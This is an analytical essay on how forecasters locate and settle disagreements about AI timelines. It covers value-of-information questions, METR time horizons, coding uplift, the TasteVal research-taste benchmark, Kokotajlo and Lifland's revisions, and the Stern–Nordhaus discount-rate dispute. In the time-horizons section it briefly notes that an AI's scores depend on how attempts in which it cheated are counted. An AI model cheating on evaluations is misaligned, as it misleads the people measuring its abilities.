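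The answers to these questions can also widen a disagreement. The question about alignment researchers' opinions would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, more than any other question. In that pair, Riley, the concerned participant, would go from 30% to 33.8% if the researchers didn't halve their estimates, while Claire, the skeptic, wouldn't update either way. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question said the result wouldn't affect their forecasts.

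Low-scoring questions can still be worth watching, because VOI gives little weight to unlikely events. Two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question about these disasters scored low because the median skeptic gave the pair only a 0.25% chance of happening.

The exact order of the questions shouldn't carry much weight. To see how far the rankings depended on chance, the researchers drew new samples of 11 from the participants in each group. The question about alignment researchers' opinions stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters' opinions ranked above each of the other questions in about 75% of the samples, but much of their ranking was noise. More time to think could also change whether an event raised or lowered a forecast. When concerned participants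 spent ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which would make the disasters a reason for less concern.

### Asking language models for their cruxes

The language models that Reber and colleagues studied were poor at predicting their own cruxes. To find the actual cruxes, the researchers had an AI program make 30 forecasts for each event from the forecasting site Metaculus (one event had 29) and nine for each basketball game, before anyone knew the outcomes. A model then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions they disagreed on.

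Separately, the researchers asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any of the forecasts. They pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. For comparison, they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels and counted again. Fewer groups contained both kinds with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive. One actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

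The models' instructions could partly explain why the predictions scored worse than a shuffle. Shuffling mixes the two lists, so it shows how much they would overlap if they came from the same source. A lower score means the lists differ systematically. The model making predictions was told to look for uncertain facts that reasonable analysts would dispute, whereas the model comparing forecasts was told to look for specific premises that it could check. Still, predictions that overlap so little with the actual cruxes are a poor guide to what to investigate first. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of them.

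The basketball games are the fairer test because the same model made the forecasts and predicted the cruxes, and it had all the scouting reports the forecasts relied on. For the Metaculus events, a different model predicted the cruxes from the question alone, without the news the forecasting program found online.

The comparison also doesn't show how much each actual crux mattered. Two forecasts can differ about an earlier game and still give nearly the same probability of winning the next one. CruxBench, a separate benchmark that Reber and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring importance by scoring a model's proposed crux on how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. Scores are in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. The best model scored 0.016 bits, very little more than the 0.007 bits scored by picking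 the moment at random. The random score is above zero because market prices also move for other reasons.

Neither study tested people. A language model's forecasts of the same game differ because of random variation in its output and in which reports it reads, whereas two people who disagree may have held their convictions for years and know a good deal about them. People also seem able to find better cruxes with help. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the results initial evidence that structured interviews can produce questions with higher VOI than existing methods (p = 0.025).

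But people can misjudge what will change their minds. In the 2023 collaboration, concerned participants often didn't expect particular AI policies to affect their forecasts much, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because governments had started to take notice. This result and the six questions that scored zero together give a better reason to distrust people's unaided lists of cruxes than anything about language models does.

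### Asking people and swapping inputs

VOI and VOD depend on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't received. Swapping values in a shared model requires less self-knowledge. Ana has to say how quickly she thinks time horizons are doubling, but she doesn't have to know whether that affects her forecast, because the model calculates the effect. She could find the crux by swapping even if she was wrong about which of her opinions it was.

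A shared model also fixes what each answer means, which the participants in the collaboration could rarely agree on. In the time-horizon example, learning that either Ana or Ben was right about the doubling time would close at least 21 of the 44 months between the dates the model gives for them. That is about half their gap, compared with about 5% for the best question in 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The 5% comes from people's estimates of what they would come to believe about extinction. The 21 months is a change in the model's output, and Ana and Ben would change their beliefs to match only if they accepted the measurement and trusted the model.

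They can check this by asking each other how much they would change their forecasts if the disagreement were settled, which VOI depends on. After Ben swaps Ana's doubling time into his settings, he can say what date he would believe if somebody showed that she was right. If the model moves his date by 31 months but he would move it by only five, the doubling time is a crux in the model but much less of one for him. They would also need to estimate how likely anyone is to measure the doubling time well enough to convince them both, which swapping the values doesn't show.

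## Whether evidence on a located crux ends the disagreement

Once Ana and Ben know they disagree about a doubling time, somebody still has to measure it well enough to convince them both. Researchers have tried to measure most of the quantities that matter in the AI Futures Model, but some are much easier to measure than others.

### Time horizons

METR's results are the most direct evidence on how fast time horizons grow, and statisticians have started to check them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the scores of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR usually times about four engineers on each task and averages the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid times, so it used an expert's value instead.

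METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data, which gave better predictions on held-out tasks. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

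This matters for the argument about superexponential growth because some of the fast growth after GPT-4 may have come from the scale. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors had to cross the flat stretch, where small improvements produce large jumps in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend over the years, though, and their result gives no reason to doubt the more recent growth above 30 minutes.

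At the other end of the scale, METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule and leaves AIs above that limit out of its trend. Those are the AIs whose results would help most to settle the argument about growth. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes 4 months:

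| Time from now | Every doubling equal | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 hours | 167 hours |
| 2 years | 1,024 hours | About 6,600 hours |

After a year the two forecasts differ by only 30%, which measurement noise could easily hide. After two years they differ more than sixfold, but by then both are far beyond what METR can currently measure. Longer tasks would help, but timing them is expensive because someone has to pay several engineers to spend weeks on each one. The results also depend on scoring choices. For example, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol vary with how it counts attempts in which the AI cheated.

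The horizon that AC requires is even harder to settle, because nobody can observe it until AC exists. In its August update, the AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness of the method and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to AC. Ana and Ben could come to agree completely about the doubling time and still have no measurement to help them agree on the required horizon.

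### Coding speed and revenue

The August update therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, where the forecasters have a clearer idea of what AC requires. But current uplift is uncertain, with estimates ranging from METR's 1.04x to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour.

The growth rate is no more certain, because the estimate depends on two surveys at one company. In September 2025, a group of Anthropic staff selected for heavy use of its coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x. In April 2026, the geometric mean in another survey was 4x. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer AI was unusually good for its date. The two surveys had different respondents and used different averages,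 so some of the increase may not be real.

Kokotajlo's defence is that exaggeration doesn't affect the measured growth rate unless it gets worse over time. This is true if staff always overstate *uplift minus one* by the same factor. But if they overstated uplift itself by a fifth both times, the true values would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and uplift minus one would have grown 56-fold. A constant bias can therefore make growth look slower than it was.

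A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that uplift measures the wrong thing, because a company still needs its programmers however much faster they become, while AC means that it doesn't. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. The reader accepted that uplift and AC might be related but suggested a more direct measure, the coding experience of employees at small companies that have successfully shipped software. If people with no experience begin shipping products, the reader argued, AI is replacing coders and not just helping them.

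Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to count. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. One reader noted that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved. Another noted that pilot projects and supplier financing could raise revenue without any improvement in AI. The forecasters also have to guess how much revenue a company with AC would have.

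Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for AC. This agreement deserves some weight, but one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland also saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

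Kokotajlo also uses the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But the pace depends on which measures go into the average. In an earlier assessment, the pace was 65%, but uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level while revenue had reached 80%, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Two people could accept every measurement in that assessment and still get very different averages by choosing different measures to include.

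### A measurement of research taste

Until recently, nobody had measured research taste directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October, comes much closer to doing so than the proxies behind the AI Futures Model's estimates. It gives an AI one of eight research problems, such as preparing training data or training a small language model. The AI proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same one in every attempt, writes the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the AI's result is compared with the best human attempt.

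The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If an AI needs 20 hours of computing to match a score the expert reached with 40, its multiplier is 2. The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading AIs, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent growth rate of taste into the AI Futures Model. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they assumed that taste improves as quickly in real AI research as on their small problems.

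A skeptic can find a reason for doubt in the same data. When AI was scored on the quality of its final result, regardless of computing time, its performance relative to the expert doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because the last improvements on a problem usually take the most computing, so an AI whose final result is only slightly better than the expert's may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier.

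The compute multiplier is closer to taste in the AI Futures Model, which is how much a company learns from a given number of experiments. But the fast trend covers less than a year, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5 months. Measured against ECI scores instead of dates, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points before the break and has doubled every 4.6 points since. Someone who thinks the break is temporary could use the older rate, which is more than three times slower. Ana and Ben's disagreement about how quickly taste improves might therefore become a disagreement about whether to extend the trend from before or after the break.

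They could also disagree about whether TasteVal covers the part of taste that matters. It assigns the problems, so it doesn't test whether an AI can choose ones worth solving. It also reports a score quickly after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the problems, the multipliers of two AIs fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the growth rate would differ without scores.

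None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a truly new idea. Neither did any of the human solutions, so this doesn't show that the AIs are less original than people. It also leaves open whether progress would continue on problems that require new ideas.

Other tests are less favourable. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading AIs propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, then had another AI attempt all 415. The AIs' first choices matched the experiment that AI judges valued most more often than random choices would have. But Kanke couldn't show that they did better than picking the first experiment on the list. AIs may be worse at ranking ideas before trying any of them than at improving a solution one experiment at a time.

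The measurement problem may be permanent for the least structured parts of research. Anthropic built a test of how well AIs judge research proposals, and it notes that human experts often disagree about which proposal is better. It therefore concentrated on cases where experts agree, which gives the test clear answers but leaves out cases where experienced researchers have different taste.

### What the new data did to two forecasts

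Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, and both revised their forecasts in 2026 as new evidence arrived. Between December and April, each moved his median for AC about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project (2026) gave four reasons in its April update. METR had released a new version of its tests, newly tested AIs had continued the fast trend, both men had shortened their estimates of doubling times, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought AC required, at 80% success, from three years to one.

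The first two reasons are data. The shorter doubling times are based mostly on data, but also on a reassessment of old results, and the two men interpreted the same evidence slightly differently. No test had measured the requirement, so Kokotajlo's lower figure was a judgement, which he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The method for dividing a gap between two people can also divide one person's change of mind. This table shows simple arithmetic for Kokotajlo's two changes, starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours and making each doubling 10% quicker than the last:

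| Horizon required | First doubling takes 5.5 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 39 months | 29 months |
| 1 working year | 37 months | 27 months |

The shorter doubling time saves about 10 months, and the lower requirement saves 2 or 3. If every doubling took the same time, the shorter doubling time would save 16 to 18 months and the lower requirement 6 to 9. Either way, most of the change comes from the doubling time, so Kokotajlo was mainly responding to data. The calculation leaves out the rest of the model, so it only approximates how much each change contributed to his actual revision.

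The table also helps explain why the gap between the two men barely closed. In December, both had a median doubling time of 5.5 months. The best new evidence was about doubling time, where they already agreed, so it moved both forecasts in the same direction. Evidence like this can be very informative about when AC will arrive but nearly useless for settling a disagreement between two particular people. By April their medians differed by half a month, which in this arithmetic puts their dates three or four months further apart. Kokotajlo's lower requirement also brought only his own date forward.

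The AI Futures Project's forecasters also considered evidence that is harder to express as a parameter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers they respect at AI companies kept predicting that automated AI research would arrive even sooner than the forecasters expected. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight, because many others expect automated AI research to arrive later.

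The August revision produced a better example of convergence. Early results from TasteVal persuaded Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly research taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3, in the model's units. Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 3 because it was already higher, so the measurement narrowed their difference on this parameter by about a fifth. Lifland also raised his estimate of the best human researchers' taste, relative to the median, from 3.7 to 4, the value Kokotajlo was using. These changes mostly affect takeoff, so they could do little to narrow the gap between their AC dates.

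The project also changed the model's structure in August. The new version simulates the training run a company needs before a software improvement can produce a better AI. This partly answers the objection that earlier versions let AI improve itself without any delay. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with either man's settings, just as the new data in April had affected both forecasts.

In the discussion under the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Measured as a ratio of the time remaining, the forecasts had been moving apart for a couple of years. Their AC forecasts have also moved apart by this measure. At the end of 2025, Lifland expected to wait about one and a half times as long as Kokotajlo, and by April almost twice as long.

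A reply, evidently from Lifland, rejected the ratio as a measure. Forecasts of one day and ten days differ tenfold, but people should act in much the same way on both. The ratio also grows as the earlier date gets closer, even if neither person changes their mind. The reply didn't favour the plain difference either, because a one-year gap matters more when the dates are close. Since the difference had stayed about the same, the reply called the situation "somewhat concerning". Another reply reported growing angst about it and suggested that the forecasters talk to each other more.

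The reader had also asked which milestones would resolve the difference, but the replies didn't include any. Waiting until a predicted date may not help much either. Suppose Kokotajlo gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and Lifland gives it 30%. If AC hasn't arrived by then, Lifland will have given that outcome a 70% chance and Kokotajlo 50%. An observer who began with equal trust in both should then favour Lifland by only 7 to 5.

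Some readers wanted the forecasters to agree before asking anyone else to update. One asked whether they were failing to persuade each other or were just independent researchers who shared a blog. Others preferred a range of views without pressure to conform. That seems wise, because if Lifland and Kokotajlo compromised only because the gap between their forecasts was embarrassing, readers would lose information about how differently two well-informed people can interpret the same evidence.

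### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Economists have had a dispute of this kind about climate change. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, in which Nicholas Stern and his team called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus had long recommended starting with modest cuts and increasing them. His model, DICE, links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage from warming to calculate the best carbon price.

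The two economists differed sharply over the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than the same benefit today. Both used a standard formula:

discount rate = time preference + η × growth in consumption per person

Time preference is the discount on people's welfare just because it comes later. The other term reflects the idea that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and future people will probably be richer. The higher η is, the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

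| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference | 0.1% a year | 1.5% a year |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth | 1.3% a year | About 2% a year |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | About 5.5% |
| Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $249 | $5 |

In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus tested how much this mattered by putting Stern's values into DICE. With Nordhaus's own settings, the optimal carbon price in DICE was about $35 per ton of carbon in 2015, and the optimal cut in emissions was 14%. With Stern's time preference and η, they were about $360 and 53%. Stern had estimated the damage from emissions at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $310 per ton of carbon. The years and definitions don't match exactly, but changing these two values brought DICE close to Stern's conclusion with the same climate assumptions.

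In a third run, Nordhaus kept Stern's very low time preference but raised η until the model's interest rates resembled those in real markets. The carbon price fell back close to his original result. A low time preference couldn't produce Stern's price without a low η, even though time preference had received most of the public attention. η also has the larger effect in the formula. At 2% growth, replacing only Nordhaus's time preference with Stern's lowers the discount rate from 5.5% to 4.1%, while replacing only η lowers it to 3.5%.

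The runs located the dispute about as clearly as a shared model can, but neither man had to give up his position. Stern thought it wrong to count people's welfare for less because they are born later, and no measurement of the climate or the economy can refute that. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should be consistent with the returns people actually require on their investments, so market data bears on his argument but not on Stern's. They disagreed about what sort of evidence could justify a discount rate as well as about the rate itself.

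*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, later surveyed about 200 economists who had published on the subject. Their recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. They also disagreed about inputs such as time preference, for which the most common answer was zero but the average was 1.1%. Even so, more than three quarters said they would be comfortable with a discount rate of 2%, and 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. That range includes Stern's 1.4% but not Nordhaus's 5.5%.

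The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show that Nordhaus's runs moved economists closer to agreement. It does suggest that people can all accept a number while still disagreeing about the ethics behind it. Asking each person for an acceptable range as well as a best estimate makes this easier to see.

The date of AC doesn't depend on any ethical parameter, so in principle evidence could settle it. The climate case is closer to arguments about what to do with a forecast, such as how to weigh future generations against people who would die waiting for new medicines if governments slowed AI down. Better measurements of time horizons wouldn't settle those arguments.

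### Experiments on shared models

Nordhaus's runs and Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions show how particular experts used a model, but not whether those experts would have understood each other just as well without one. The most relevant research is on *group model building*, in which a facilitator helps people with different views of a problem work together to diagram its causes and effects, and sometimes to turn the diagram into a simulation.

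Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in *Group Model Building Effectiveness* (2002). Most of the reports said that participants had learned about the problem, communicated better or moved towards agreement. But most were case studies, often based on participants' own impressions, and few included a comparison group. People who spend several days discussing a problem with a good facilitator may understand each other better even if they don't build a model. The review therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much the model contributes, and none of its cases concerned AI forecasts.

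The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk doesn't show whether sharing a model narrows disagreement, because it had no control group and no shared numerical model. Kokotajlo and Lifland did build a model together, and their forecast dates for AC were still about two years apart in April. But they are only two people, and nobody knows how far apart their dates would have been if they had worked separately.

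A proper experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could recruit pairs who disagree about timelines and randomly assign half the pairs to talk with a facilitator and half to spend the same time with a facilitator and a shared model. Afterwards, each person would predict how their partner's forecast would change if a particular quantity turned out higher or lower, to test whether the pair had located their disagreement. The researchers would also measure the gap between the partners' forecasts then and again some months later, to see whether the forecasts converged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups, they would need about 64 pairs in each, or 256 people in total, compared with 22 in the 2023 study.
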